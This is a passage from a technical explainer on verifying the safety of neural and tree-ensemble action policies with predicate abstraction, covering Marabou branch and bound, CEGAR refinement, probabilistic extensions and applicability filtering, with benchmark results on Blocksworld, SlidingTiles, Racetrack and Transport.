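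The third way avoids Z3 for network queries altogether. The verifier runs branch and bound around Marabou, as in the three calls above. The procedure that Vinzent and colleagues published in 2021 works as follows:

1. Call Marabou on the relaxed query. If there is no solution, answer "no" for this branch.
2. If every state variable in the solution is a whole number, answer "yes".
3. Otherwise, pick a state variable v with a fractional value α.
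4. Repeat the procedure with v at least α rounded up. If the answer is "yes", stop.
5. Repeat it with v at most α rounded down, and return that answer.

There are then two nested searches. Marabou splits neurons until it has settled a relaxed query, and the outer search splits state variables until a solution is an actual state or every branch has failed. Only the outer search has to enforce whole-number values, so it would work with any complete network verifier that returns its solutions, including faster solvers developed since 2022.

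A "yes" from branch and bound also provides a concrete witness. The 2023 verifier relies on such witnesses to choose new predicates. Where the policy doesn't match a step of an abstract path, the verifier looks for conditions that separate the state where the mismatch occurs from the witness of that step. A fractional point like x = 2.5 would be no use for this because the system can't be in that state.

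### Why the splitting ends

If α lies between k and k + 1, the split leaves the values of v up to k in one branch and those from k + 1 upwards in the other. Because α lay strictly inside the old range, each branch keeps at least one value and loses at least one. Every state variable has a bounded range, so the splitting must end. A branch ends at the latest when each variable has only one value left, because any solution must then consist of whole numbers.

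This argument also limits the number of calls. The final branches don't overlap, and each contains at least one combination of whole-number values. If the variables' ranges allow N combinations, there are at most N final branches and therefore at most 2N − 1 calls. For B, N = 2, so the three calls in the example were the worst case. For a coarse abstraction with many variables, N can be in the millions, so the limit alone doesn't guarantee a short search. In practice, the search stays short because refuting one relaxation usually rules out many combinations at once.

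The search is guaranteed to end only because the variables have bounded ranges. For example, if x and y can be any whole numbers from 0 upwards, the guard 2x − 2y = 1 has no whole-number solution because the left side is always even, but it has real ones such as x = 0.5 and y = 0. Branching to x ≥ 1 leads to y = 0.5, branching to y ≥ 1 leads to x = 1.5, and so on without end. If both variables are capped at 1,000, the search ends after about 2,000 splits.

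Policy predicate abstraction wouldn't reach this search for such a guard, because Z3 first checks whether the operator is applicable, using whole numbers and leaving out the network. A test for even numbers is enough to reject it. Small exact tests can catch contradictions that the relaxation misses, which is another reason to keep them before the relaxed network queries.

### Five configurations compared

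In their ICAPS 2022 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues compared five ways of deciding the transition tests that remain after the test without the policy:

| Configuration | Relaxed test with Marabou | What follows a relaxed "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Base | no | Z3 decides every query |
| Mar+Z3 | yes | Z3 |
| Mar+Z3(Mar) | yes | Z3, with neurons fixed by Marabou's bounds |
| BnB(Mar) | yes | branch and bound around Marabou |
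| Mar | yes | nothing; the transition stays |

The first four compute the same abstraction. Mar can keep false transitions, but a safety proof based on it is still valid.

Base built the abstraction for only a few of the predicate sets within 12 hours. Mar+Z3, which adds the relaxed test, did much better but was still quite ineffective. Fixing neurons could improve performance substantially further, most visibly in Racetrack. The decisive step was to stop using Z3 for queries that contain the network, as BnB(Mar) and Mar do. BnB(Mar) gives exact answers and was only slightly slower than Mar, which gives relaxed ones. The results are plotted on a logarithmic scale without average speed-ups, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

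The ranking makes sense given what each configuration does after the relaxed test fails to refute a query. As an invented example, suppose the relaxed test takes 1 second and fails to refute 30% of queries. If branch and bound then needs four more calls of half a second each, the average rises to 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 seconds. If Z3 takes 60 seconds instead, the average is 1 + 0.3 × 60 = 19 seconds. In general, branch and bound is faster whenever its extra calls together take less time than one exact call to Z3. The extra calls also cover smaller input regions, which tends to leave fewer neurons undecided.

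The 2021 workshop paper compares the methods in more detail, but only on Racetrack, with networks of 16, 24, 32 and 64 neurons per hidden layer. Vinzent and colleagues found branch and bound faster than Marabou followed by Z3, even though Z3 received Marabou's neuron bounds. The gap narrowed as they added predicates. In a second experiment, they fixed the predicates and gradually raised the number of start states to 1,000. With some predicate sets, the Z3 version finished no runs. With the others, branch and bound appeared in the plots to take the same time as the relaxed test alone.

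More surprisingly, the relaxed test alone produced almost the same abstraction as the exact methods. In the experiment with growing numbers of start states, it visibly lost precision only for the network with 16 neurons per layer and 30 predicates.

Part of the explanation is that the exact test without the network removes some transitions that the relaxed network test would accept. Suppose an operator doubles x, the source group is {1, 2} and the target is {3}. The relaxed test may find x = 1.5, but Z3 rejects the transition without considering the network, because no whole number doubled is 3. A false transition therefore survives only if the operator leads to the target both from a whole-number state and from a fractional point where the policy also picks the right label. For the transition from B to A, the whole-number state is x = 2 and the fractional point is x = 2.5.

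Adding predicates makes such pairs rarer. Once the predicates distinguish every value of every variable, each source group contains a single state and no fractional points. The relaxed test is then exact, and the two methods do the same work.

A single false transition can make a safety proof fail, as in the small system, so BnB(Mar) may be worth its slightly longer running time despite Mar's good results. A verifier could also run Mar first and use branch and bound only on the transitions along an unsafe path, because the others don't affect the verdict. Vinzent and colleagues did not test this combination. They reported in 2026 that the relaxed checks carry over directly to operators with known probabilities, and that such operators add little overhead when computing the abstraction.

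### Start states proved safe in 2022

When the abstraction contains an unsafe path, some start states may still be safe. For this reason, the 2022 verifier doesn't stop at the first unsafe group but builds everything that is reachable. It then counts the abstract start states from which no path leads to an unsafe group. Vinzent and colleagues report these counts for BnB(Mar) on three problems:

| Problem | Abstract start states proved safe | Predicates needed |
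|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | all | all except those about cost counters |
| SlidingTiles | 4,839 of 4,900 | all except those about cost counters; many states needed fewer |
| Racetrack | none until the abstraction became exact | all |

Blocksworld is the clearest success, since the proofs work without the cost counters that probably exhausted the memory of explicit enumeration.

In SlidingTiles, the verifier proved 98.8% of the start states safe and left 61 open. An open start state may still be safe, since the path from it may be spurious. However, bounded model checking found a two-step run to an unsafe state for the cost-ignoring network with 16 neurons per layer, so at least that policy could not be proved safe from every start state. The paper gives one count for SlidingTiles and doesn't say which network it is for, so it's unclear how many of the 61 are genuine failures.

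Racetrack does not support using the abstraction to prove safety, because once each group contains only one state, a verifier can enumerate the states instead. The difficulty likely arises because a small change in position or velocity can decide whether the car hits a wall, so even a slightly coarser group includes both safe moves and crashes.

In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues combined the best configuration from 2022 with their automatic search for predicates. On 27 policies for Blocksworld, SlidingTiles and Transport, their main version proved 14 safe and 6 unsafe, and ran out of time on the other 7. The 14 include the cost-ignoring SlidingTiles policies with 32 and 64 neurons per layer, which are safe from every start state. Proving this took 39,868 and 42,286 seconds respectively, just under the 12-hour limit.

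## How can a verifier ask fewer queries?

The number of transition tests depends mainly on the predicates, which Vinzent and colleagues still chose by hand in 2022. Their 2023 verifier starts with no predicates and adds them only after a false alarm. It also keeps answers from earlier abstractions and stops each search at the first unsafe path.

### Starting coarse and refining

This approach is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues described it in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). The verifier looks for an unsafe path in a coarse abstraction. If there is none, the system is safe, and if a real run follows the path, the system is unsafe. Otherwise the verifier finds the shortest initial part of the path that no real run can follow, splits the last group in that part, and tries again. (Network verification has another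 method of the same name, described in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022), which merges neurons rather than states.)

In the small system, the loop starts with all six states in one group. This group contains starting states and the unsafe state, so the abstraction is unsafe before any step. But no starting state is unsafe, so this is a false alarm, and the verifier adds the unsafety condition as a predicate. Written as an inequality, the predicate is x ≥ 1, which separates {0} from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. Only reset could lead from the larger group to {0}, and the policy doesn't pick it in any of those five states. The policy is therefore safe, and the proof needed one predicate instead of the two chosen by hand. The remaining network query is harder, though, because both hidden neurons are undecided when x ranges from 1 to 5, while only one was undecided in B.

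### When the policy doesn't take the transition

In ordinary predicate abstraction, a path is spurious only if the operators don't allow it. Vinzent and colleagues also had to handle paths that the operators allow but the policy doesn't follow.

Suppose a different policy resets only at x = 5 and stays everywhere else. It is safe because a run that starts at 2 or 3 never moves. But with the predicate x ≥ 1, the abstraction has a transition from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} to {0}, with x = 5 as its witness. A reset is also possible from the starting state x = 2, so checking the operators alone cannot rule out the path. The path is spurious only because the policy stays at 2 and 3.

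To avoid a formula with one copy of the network per step, the 2023 verifier tests a single run. The test also separates the two kinds of false alarm:

1. Z3 checks whether some start state in the path's first group allows the first operator, then the first two, and so on up to the unsafe state. These formulas leave out the network.
2. If Z3 finds no such run, the operators are to blame. The verifier adds predicates for the guard that failed, or for the unsafety condition if only the last check failed.
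3. If Z3 finds a complete run, the verifier evaluates the policy on each of its states. If the policy picks the required label every time, the run proves it unsafe.
4. If the policy picks another label at some state, the verifier adds predicates that split the states there.

The run must start in the right group and use the same operators as the abstract path, but it may pass through other groups. Several abstract paths can share the same sequence of operators, so a single refinement can deal with more than one path.

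New predicates must also let the abstraction track a condition along the path, so the verifier adds the condition's weakest preconditions, which are what must hold before each earlier step for the condition to hold later. It computes them by substituting the operator's update into the condition. If an operator "up" raises x by 1, then x ≥ 5 after an "up" step requires x ≥ 4 before it, and x ≥ 3 before the previous "up" step. The verifier adds all three conditions as predicates.

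Vinzent and Hoffmann (2022) discuss two stronger refinements in *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, an earlier workshop version. The first also traces the guards of all earlier operators, which removes a spurious initial part in a single round, but in preliminary tests it added too many irrelevant predicates and was significantly slower. The second uses the policy's decision as a predicate, such as "the policy picks reset". They decided against it because every such predicate would add another copy of the network to the transition tests.

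### Why one run per round is enough

The policy may deviate from the run Z3 found but follow the same operators from another start state. Refining the abstraction anyway can delay the discovery of a real violation, but the verifier will never wrongly report "safe", because every abstraction of an unsafe policy contains an unsafe path.

Each round separates at least two states that shared a group, so a system with N states allows at most N − 1 rounds. After N − 1 rounds, every group would contain a single state, and an unsafe path would be a real run of the policy. This limit is too high to be useful for large systems, but the successful proofs and refutations of 2023 took at most 72 rounds.

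### Where to split

When the policy rejects a run, the verifier can use two states. The rejected state is the one on the run where the policy picked the wrong label, and the witness is the one where it picks the right label. Vinzent and colleagues compare two ways of using them. Concretization exclusion separates the rejected state from every other state by adding the predicates v ≤ s − 1 and v ≥ s + 1 for each variable v, where s is the value of v in the rejected state. Witness splitting separates the rejected state only from the witness, by adding one predicate for each variable on which they differ.

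For the policy that resets only at x = 5, suppose Z3 proposes a reset from x = 2. The two methods then continue as follows:

| Method | Rejected state | New predicates | Groups afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness splitting | 2 | x ≥ 5 | {0}, {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5} | safe |
| Concretization exclusion | 2 | x ≥ 2, x ≥ 3 | {0}, {1}, {2}, {3, 4, 5} | false alarm from x = 3 |
| Concretization exclusion, next round | 3 | x ≥ 4 | {0}, {1}, {2}, {3}, {4, 5} | safe |

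If Z3 had returned 3 first, concretization exclusion would also have finished in one round, because its predicates x ≥ 3 and x ≥ 4 separate both starting states from 5.

In the experiments, concretization exclusion was faster on 11 of the 27 policies, mostly easy ones, and usually needed fewer rounds. Witness splitting settled 20 policies, while concretization exclusion settled 17. With many variables, isolating one state can add two predicates per variable, most of which are irrelevant to the policy's decision.

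### Reusing old answers

Refinement only splits groups, so much of what the verifier learned about the old groups still holds for the new ones. Vinzent and colleagues use this in two ways:

- If no transition existed between two groups, none exists between any parts of them.
- If a transition existed and the verifier stored its witness, the transition still exists between the part that contains the witness and the part that contains the witness's successor.

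Reusing a refuted transition saves more queries than reusing a witness. If a new predicate splits both the source and the target in two, there are four new pairs to check. An old refutation rules out all four without a query, while an old witness confirms only one.

In the small system with the predicate x ≥ 1, the verifier has refuted reset from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} to {0}. If it later adds x ≥ 4, it can drop reset to {0} from both {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} without new tests. If the old witness for stay is x = 2, it shows that {1, 2, 3} has a stay transition to itself, but the verifier needs a new test to determine whether {4, 5} does too.

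### Stopping at the first unsafe path

Before the last round, the verifier needs only one unsafe path, so it can stop as soon as it finds one. Only the final round of a safety proof has to build every reachable state. Stopping early helps because the early abstractions have the widest groups and therefore the slowest network queries.

To find an unsafe path quickly, the verifier always expands the group that looks closest to the unsafe states. It measures distance by counting the predicates whose values differ from those the unsafety condition requires. For example, if the predicates are x ≥ 1 and x ≥ 5 and the unsafe state is x = 0, both predicates must be false. The group {5} then has a distance of 2, {1, 2, 3, 4} has 1 and {0} has 0.

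This table shows running times in seconds with one feature changed at a time. A dash means the verifier did not finish within the 12-hour limit.

| Policy | Full version | Without heuristic search | Without reuse | With concretization exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Blocks, cost-ignoring, 32 neurons per layer | 281 | 3,659 | 337 | 209 |
| 6 Blocks, cost-ignoring, 64 | 5,934 | – | 8,930 | 1,148 |
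| 8 Blocks, cost-ignoring, 16 | 29,156 | – | 20,036 | 31,234 |
| 6 Blocks, cost-aware, 16 | 2,413 | – | 2,524 | 27,314 |
| 8 Blocks, cost-aware, 16 (unsafe) | 169 | 28,757 | 208 | 10 |
| Transport, 16 (unsafe) | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 335 |

Heuristic search made by far the largest difference. Without it, the verifier solved seven fewer policies. It didn't help in Transport because the unsafety condition there is a single flag, set when the truck crosses the bridge with too much on board. The distance to the unsafety condition is 1 until the flag is set, so it doesn't guide the search.

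Reuse shortened 17 runs, often only slightly. In the third row, the verifier was faster without reuse. Keeping old witnesses changes which witness the verifier splits on later, and so which predicates it adds. Vinzent and colleagues found that reuse helps much more when heuristic search is off, presumably because there are then more transition tests left to avoid.

In 2022, Vinzent and Hoffmann suggested another way to reduce queries, which they had not yet tried. The verifier would build the ordinary abstraction without the network, then check the policy only along the unsafe paths found in that abstraction. For the small system with groups A, B and C, this would take one network query, for reset from B to A. But the ordinary abstraction may reach many groups that the policy never enters.

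### Results on 27 policies

The 2023 verifier proved 14 of the 27 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 open. It settled every policy that had 16 neurons per layer. Five of the seven open policies take move costs into account.

In Blocksworld, the search for predicates produced proofs without having to distinguish all states. For six blocks, the successful proofs used 28% to 35% of the full predicate set, while the hand-made sets had worked best at 40% and 56%. For the two safe 8-puzzle policies, however, the final sets contained 90% and 93% of all possible predicates, so little abstraction was left. These proofs took 72 and 66 rounds. Most rounds dealt with paths that the operators don't allow, and only 14 and 12 dealt with the policy's choices.

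Vinzent and colleagues also ran six methods from the model checker nuXmv on encodings of the same policies, including bounded model checking and three forms of CEGAR. Five of the six can prove safety in principle, but none proved any policy safe within 12 hours. An earlier attempt by Vinzent and Hoffmann, which combined bounded model checking with k-induction, also proved no policy safe. K-induction proves safety by showing that every run beyond a certain length must repeat a state, and their attempt never reached a sufficient length.

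On the unsafe policies the picture is mixed:

| Unsafe policy | Steps to an unsafe state | Witness splitting | Fastest nuXmv method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring, 16 | 2 | 281 s | 17 s |
| 8 Blocks, cost-aware, 16 | 2 | 169 s | 8 s |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware, 16 | 4 | 8,039 s | 811 s |
| Transport, 16 | 1 | 1.3 s | 246 s |
| Transport, 32 | 1 | 64 s | 1,500 s |
| Transport, 64 | 1 | 1.4 s | 16 s |

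nuXmv's bounded methods go straight for a short run, while the CEGAR loop first has to build up a useful abstraction from nothing. No single nuXmv method was fastest throughout, so the last column flatters it somewhat. A user who doesn't know whether a policy is safe could reasonably run a bounded search alongside CEGAR, since it found three of the six violations much sooner.

The verifier need not stop after an unsafe verdict either. Vinzent and Hoffmann point out that it could set aside the start state of the unsafe run it found, or that state's whole group, and continue with the remaining start states.

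### Choosing predicates by relevance

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable on which the two states differ, even if the policy ignores most of them. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) adapted VeriX, a method for explaining a network's decisions, to try to pick only the variables that matter to the policy.

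The verifier starts at the witness, lets some variables move part of the way towards the rejected state, and keeps the others fixed. If Marabou proves that the policy's choice can't change, those variables are irrelevant at that distance. The verifier adds variables to this set one at a time, starting with those that affect the outputs least, and treats the remaining ones as relevant. It then uses binary search to find the shortest distance at which at least one variable is relevant.

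The search stops once it has narrowed this distance to within 5% of the search range. This takes five halvings, each with one solver call per variable, so a problem with ten variables needs 50 extra network queries per refinement. These queries cover small regions around one state, and Vinzent and colleagues found that they take negligible time compared with the transition tests.

The team also varied where to split. Suppose a policy resets at x = 4 and x = 5, the rejected state is 2 and the witness is 5. Splitting at the witness gives x ≥ 5, which leaves 4 in the starting group and causes another false alarm. Splitting halfway between 2 and 5 gives x ≥ 4, which avoids it. If the policy resets only at 5, splitting at the witness matches the policy's choices exactly. Splitting halfway groups 4, where the policy stays, with 5, but this is harmless here because no run reaches 4.

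They ran seven versions on 18 policies, ten times each with different random seeds. At least one version finished on 16 of the policies. The versions that used VeriX had the lowest average time on seven policies, those that kept all variables on five, a simple rule that used only the most sensitive variable on three, and random choice on one. On nine policies, the average time for random choice was within the same order of magnitude as the lowest. Splitting at the witness did better overall than splitting halfway.

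Choosing relevant variables reduced the number of predicates that each policy refinement added, but the verifier then needed more rounds and often offset the reduction by adding predicates for other false alarms. For one 8-puzzle policy, the average number of policy refinements rose from 7 to 20, while the final number of predicates hardly changed, from 126 to 128. The effect on time varied by policy. With the split at the witness, VeriX cut the average time for one cost-aware 6-block policy from about 32,000 to 8,200 seconds, but raised it for a 4-block policy from about 1,400 to 10,000 seconds.

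On at least half of the solved policies, the standard deviation of each version was about as large as its average, so the single runs in the tables above may also be far from the average. For example, the main 2023 paper reports 370 seconds for the smallest cost-aware 4-block policy, but the same version averaged 15 seconds on that policy in the later experiment, though the code may have changed in between. The benefit of heuristic search is too large and consistent to be explained by this variation, but the smaller differences attributed to reuse may not be.

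### Actions with known probabilities

The verifiers described so far classify a policy as unsafe if any possible outcome of its actions can lead to an unsafe state, however rare that outcome is. In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues extended the method to operators that give each outcome a probability. A policy now counts as safe if, from every start state, its probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most a given limit. If several operators share the chosen label, the verifier assumes the most dangerous one is applied.

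Suppose *stay* fails one time in ten in the small system, and x then drops by 1. From x = 3, both outcomes remain in B. From x = 2, the failure leads to A. B therefore has two possible successor distributions under *stay*, one with all the probability on B and one with 0.9 on B and 0.1 on A. A transition test must check whether a single state in the source group sends every outcome to its assigned group. Two outcomes and three groups give nine combinations to consider instead of three, but most operators have few outcomes.

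This definition of safety has no time limit. A run from x = 2 reaches 0 within ten steps with probability about 26%, but almost surely reaches it eventually. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* unfolds its abstraction for a fixed number of steps, so its bounds apply only to runs of that length.

Vinzent and colleagues use FRET-LRTDP, a search method from probabilistic planning, to find the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state. A verifier could also find it by building the whole reachable abstraction and computing a value for every group, but would then lose the benefit of stopping early. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) had compared many probabilistic planning methods of this kind in *Goal Probability Analysis in Probabilistic Planning*, where the aim is to reach a goal rather than to avoid an unsafe state.

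LRTDP starts from pessimistic estimates, for instance that every group leads to an unsafe state with probability 1. It repeatedly simulates runs from the start, following the choices that currently look most dangerous and lowering the estimates of the groups it visits. If a choice turns out to be less dangerous than another, the search may never have to expand the groups it leads to, which avoids the network queries for those groups.

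Cycles can keep these updates from correcting an estimate. In the original small system, the policy's only transition from B leads back to B, so each update sets B's estimate to its current value. The estimate stays at 1 although the true probability is 0. FRET ("find, revise, eliminate traps") removes such cycles between searches.

### False alarms about probabilities

A single unsafe path is no longer enough to prove a policy unsafe, because its probability may be below the limit. *Probabilistic CEGAR* (Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, 2008) extended CEGAR to this situation, though not for neural policies. The method collects abstract unsafe paths, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds the limit.

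Even if every path is real, their total probability may be an overestimate. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and two unsafe paths from B have a probability of 0.3 each, for a total of 0.6. If one path is possible only from x = 2 and the other only from x = 3, no start state has an unsafe probability above 0.3. The verifier then adds a predicate that separates x = 2 from x = 3.

To detect this, the verifier uses MaxSMT, a variant of SMT in which the solver satisfies as many weighted conditions as possible. The solver looks for the start state whose possible paths have the greatest total probability. As before, the verifier leaves out the network at first, and checks whether the policy follows those paths only if the total is above the limit.

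An exact check would be a MaxSMT query that includes the network, and few neural-network solvers support such queries. Vinzent and colleagues instead take the paths that MaxSMT selected and use an ordinary yes-or-no query to check whether the policy follows all of them from one common start state. If the answer is "yes", the policy is unsafe, because these paths alone exceed the limit. If it is "no", another set of paths might still have shown that the policy is unsafe, but the verifier refines the abstraction and continues.

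The check is an under-approximation, so it can miss a real violation but never reports a false one. The transition tests, by contrast, over-approximate. A missed violation only adds rounds, because the abstraction stays unsafe until the verifier has confirmed or ruled out a violation. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop ends with the right answer, again because there are finitely many states to separate.

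The formula for this check must describe the policy's choice at each step of each path. It therefore requires the multi-step network queries that the 2023 verifier avoided, but only for sets of paths that have passed every test that doesn't involve the network.

### Bounds for 32 policies

The 2026 verifier can also find bounds on the probability by itself. It starts with a limit of 0 and moves it in steps of 0.05, keeping all predicates between steps. Each abstraction gives an upper bound and each confirmed set of paths gives a lower bound, so a run that times out still produces an interval containing the probability.

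Vinzent and colleagues changed the benchmarks so that random failures are dangerous. Blocks may drop onto the table, tiles may slide into unsafe positions, and a truck that loads more than one package may drop one. Each run again had 12 hours and 4 GB. These are some of the results for policies that may pick impossible actions:

| Policy | Probability of reaching an unsafe state | Time |
|---|---|---|
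| 4 Blocks, cost-ignoring, 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 Blocks, cost-aware, 32 | 0.27 to 0.28 | 1,145 s |
| 4 Blocks, cost-ignoring, 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 s |
| 6 Blocks, cost-ignoring, 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 s |
| 8 Blocks, cost-ignoring, 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 s |
| 8 Blocks, cost-aware, 32 | 0.84 to 1 | timeout |
| Transport, 16 | 0.10 to 1 | timeout |

The verifier finished on 16 of 32 policies, and in five of the other cases the interval was narrower than 0.3. A safety guarantee depends on the upper bound, which fell below 1 for only nine policies, eight for four blocks and one for six. Ten of the 16 completed runs showed that the policy fails with a probability of at least 0.95. This result is useful, but it takes less work than a guarantee because it only requires a large enough set of real unsafe paths.

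Searching for the bounds often took little longer than checking a single limit. For the 4-block policy with 64 neurons per layer, the whole search took 7,553 seconds, while checking one limit took between 7,119 and 7,328. But a fixed limit far above the true probability can be quicker to verify on its own. For the cost-aware policy with 32 neurons per layer, verifying a limit of 0.5 took 399 seconds on its own and 1,145 during the search.

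Analyzing the sets of paths took more than half of the time on six policies, five of which timed out. On eight policies, the verifier collected more than 10,000 paths. For example, if stay fails one time in ten in the small system, a run from x = 2 can reach 0 after any number of steps, and each pattern of successes and failures is a separate path with a low probability. It takes about 130 paths for their total probability to exceed 0.5 and about 1,000 for it to exceed 0.95. Vinzent and colleagues suggest that representing such sets more compactly might help.

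Vinzent and colleagues also encoded the policies for five probabilistic model checkers (Storm, PRISM, Modest, ePMC and PET). Almost every run exceeded the time or memory limit. The exception was Storm, which solved one 6-block policy in 180 seconds by listing the states explicitly, while the new verifier needed less than 80. None of the five was built for neural policies, and three don't accept real-valued variables, so the network's values had to be rounded for those three. The comparison shows that a direct encoding doesn't work on these problems, but it doesn't show how a model checker with built-in support for networks would perform.

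## How do the policy's form and its action rule change the cost of a query?

The verifiers described so far let the network pick an action that is impossible in the current state, which ends the run. Engineers often restrict the policy to the possible actions and take the one with the largest output. This rule, called applicability filtering, makes training easier because the network doesn't have to learn which actions are possible in each state. But it makes the transition test harder because the chosen action depends on the guards of all the other actions. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) extends policy predicate abstraction to policies with this rule.

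Filtering can also change the verdict. Suppose the small system has a third operator, "jump", which has the guard x ≥ 4 and sets x to 5. A different policy ranks jump first, reset second and stay last in every state. Without filtering, a run that starts at x = 2 ends immediately because jump is impossible there, so the policy counts as safe. With filtering, the policy chooses reset instead and the run reaches 0, so the policy counts as unsafe.

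### When does a label win?

Without filtering, the policy selects label l if its output is larger than that of every other label l′. With filtering, l must be possible, and each l′ must either have a smaller output or be impossible. In the original small system, the policy therefore selects stay if its output exceeds that of reset or if x ≤ 0.

The condition gets long when several operators share the label l′, because l′ is impossible only if all of their guards fail, and a guard fails if any of its parts fails. Marabou accepts a disjunction only as a list of alternatives, each a conjunction of linear constraints. Writing "l′ is impossible" in this form means listing every way to choose one failing part from each guard. If n operators have m-part guards, there are m^n alternatives, so six operators with three-part guards give 3^6 = 729 alternatives with six constraints each.

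Vinzent and Hoffmann avoid this by writing a separate disjunction for each operator: l beats l′, or the first part of that operator's guard fails, or the second, or the third. This gives six disjunctions of four parts each, for a total of 24 constraints instead of 4,375. The two versions are equivalent because all six disjunctions hold if l beats l′, and otherwise each requires its own guard to fail.

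The direct encoding grows quickly in Blocksworld. Excluding the versions in which the move fails, each block's label covers 7 operators with four blocks, 11 with six and 15 with eight. If every guard had three parts, the direct encoding would need 2,187 alternatives for a single rival label with four blocks, 177,147 with six and more than 14 million with eight.

### Shorter disjunctions

Inside a disjunction, Marabou works only with bounds on single variables. For a constraint such as x − y ≥ 1, it introduces a new variable a, adds the equation x − y + a = 1 to the query and puts the bound a ≤ 0 into the disjunction. The constraint x − y ≥ 3 would get another variable and equation. Vinzent and Hoffmann let both constraints share the variable a = y − x, with the bounds a ≤ −1 and a ≤ −3. The comparison between l and l′ occurs in all six disjunctions above, so it needs one new variable instead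 of six.

The verifier can also remove parts of a disjunction whose truth is already settled. Consider a constraint Σ d·v ≥ c, where each variable v has a coefficient d and lies between lo(v) and up(v). The constraint always holds if

Σ over d > 0 of d·lo(v) + Σ over d < 0 of d·up(v) ≥ c,

and it never holds if

Σ over d > 0 of d·up(v) + Σ over d < 0 of d·lo(v) < c.

Interval arithmetic can show whether a constraint always holds or never holds within the variables' bounds. If x lies between 2 and 3 and y between 0 and 1, then 2x − y is at least 2·2 − 1 = 3, so the constraint 2x − y ≥ 3 always holds. If y can be as high as 2, the minimum drops to 2 and the constraint is undecided. When one part of a disjunction always holds, the verifier drops the whole disjunction. It can also leave out any part that never holds.

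When the verifier tests the action `stay` in the small system, x ≤ 0 never holds in B or C, so only the comparison with `reset` remains. In A = {0, 1}, x ≤ 0 is true for one state and false for the other, so the solver must consider both cases. Coarse groups therefore leave guards undecided, just as they leave neurons undecided.

The applicability test, which the verifier already runs as an early filter, can also simplify the query. If an operator cannot be applied anywhere in the source group, its disjunction always holds and can be removed.

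Vinzent and Hoffmann also changed the safety property. Under the earlier definition, a policy could be unsafe because of something that happened after it reached its goal. In the new version, called reach-avoid, a run stops at the goal. The verifier adds "this is not a goal state" to every guard and to the unsafety condition. If the goal has several parts, this adds one more disjunction, which the same simplifications can shorten.

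A state that satisfies both the goal and the unsafety condition counts as a success in this encoding, but as a violation in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, where only the states before the last one have to be non-goal states.

### What filtering costs

Vinzent and Hoffmann tested the four enhancements (separate disjunctions, shared variables, and the two ways of removing settled parts) on the same 27 policies as in 2023. The table gives running times in seconds, and a dash means that the verifier exceeded the limit of 12 hours or 4 GB.

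| Policy | Filtering, no enhancements | Filtering, separate disjunctions only | Filtering, all four | No filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Blocks, cost-ignoring, 16 | 8,550 | 27 | 17 | 5 |
| 4 Blocks, cost-ignoring, 64 | 29,202 | 1,534 | 214 | 14 |
| 4 Blocks, cost-aware, 16 | 41,459 | 113 | 40 | 27 |
| 6 Blocks, cost-ignoring, 16 | – | 39,090 | 22,756 | 98 |
| 6 Blocks, cost-ignoring, 32 | – | 21,132 | 7,620 | 68 |
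| 6 Blocks, cost-ignoring, 64 | – | – | – | 613 |
| 8 Blocks, cost-ignoring, 16 | – | – | – | 7,918 |

Without enhancements, the verifier settled 7 policies. Separate disjunctions alone raised this to 17, and all four enhancements together raised it to 18. On the first policy in the table, the general bound check alone cut the time to 18 seconds, while sharing variables alone left it at 8,654 seconds. With every enhancement except separate disjunctions, the verifier took 19 seconds on that policy but failed on every policy for six or eight blocks, where the direct encoding is largest.

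Vinzent and Hoffmann conclude that the enhancements make verification with filtering nearly as fast as verification without it, which is true for most of the four-block policies and for the 8-puzzle. For six blocks, filtering still made the verifier 232 times slower on one policy and 112 times slower on another. With filtering, the verifier also failed to settle four Blocksworld policies that it could settle without filtering. Almost all of the extra time comes from filtering, since stopping at goals added no significant time. Stopping at goals also changed no verdict.

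On the 8-puzzle, the verifier settled three more policies with filtering than without, probably because the verdicts were easier to reach. It proved the cost-ignoring policy with 32 neurons per layer safe in 15,789 seconds without filtering, but found the same network unsafe in 12,263 seconds with filtering. Filtering affects a policy only where it picks an impossible action, so this policy had been safe only because it got stuck. The same must be true of the version with 64 neurons per layer, which the 2023 verifier had proved safe and which is unsafe with filtering.

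All six 8-puzzle policies were unsafe with filtering. The later work on tree ensembles left out the 8-puzzle because the networks never reach the goal. The 2023 proofs are still correct, and their running times are still informative about the verifier, but they don't show that a useful policy is safe. The networks were trained without filtering, so networks trained with it might do better.

### Policies made of decision trees

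Only the transition test needs a specialized solver. If a different solver answers that test correctly for another kind of policy, the rest of the method and its safety guarantee still apply. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* uses this substitution to verify policies made of decision trees.

A decision tree compares one variable with a constant at each branching point and ends in a leaf, which gives every action a score. An ensemble adds up the scores from several trees, and the policy picks the action with the highest total. Two trees are enough to reproduce the small network's outputs in all six states:

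- The first tree gives reset a score of 0 if x < 4 and −1 otherwise, and always gives stay 0.25.
- The second tree gives reset 0 if x < 5 and −1 otherwise, and always gives stay 0.

Reset therefore totals 0 up to x = 3, −1 at x = 4 and −2 at x = 5. The query from B to A, which was the hardest for the network, is now trivial. All values from 2 to 3 end in the same leaf of each tree, so reset scores 0 throughout that range and stay beats it. Fractional values don't complicate the query because the score can change only at a threshold, whereas the network's output rises and falls again between 2 and 3.

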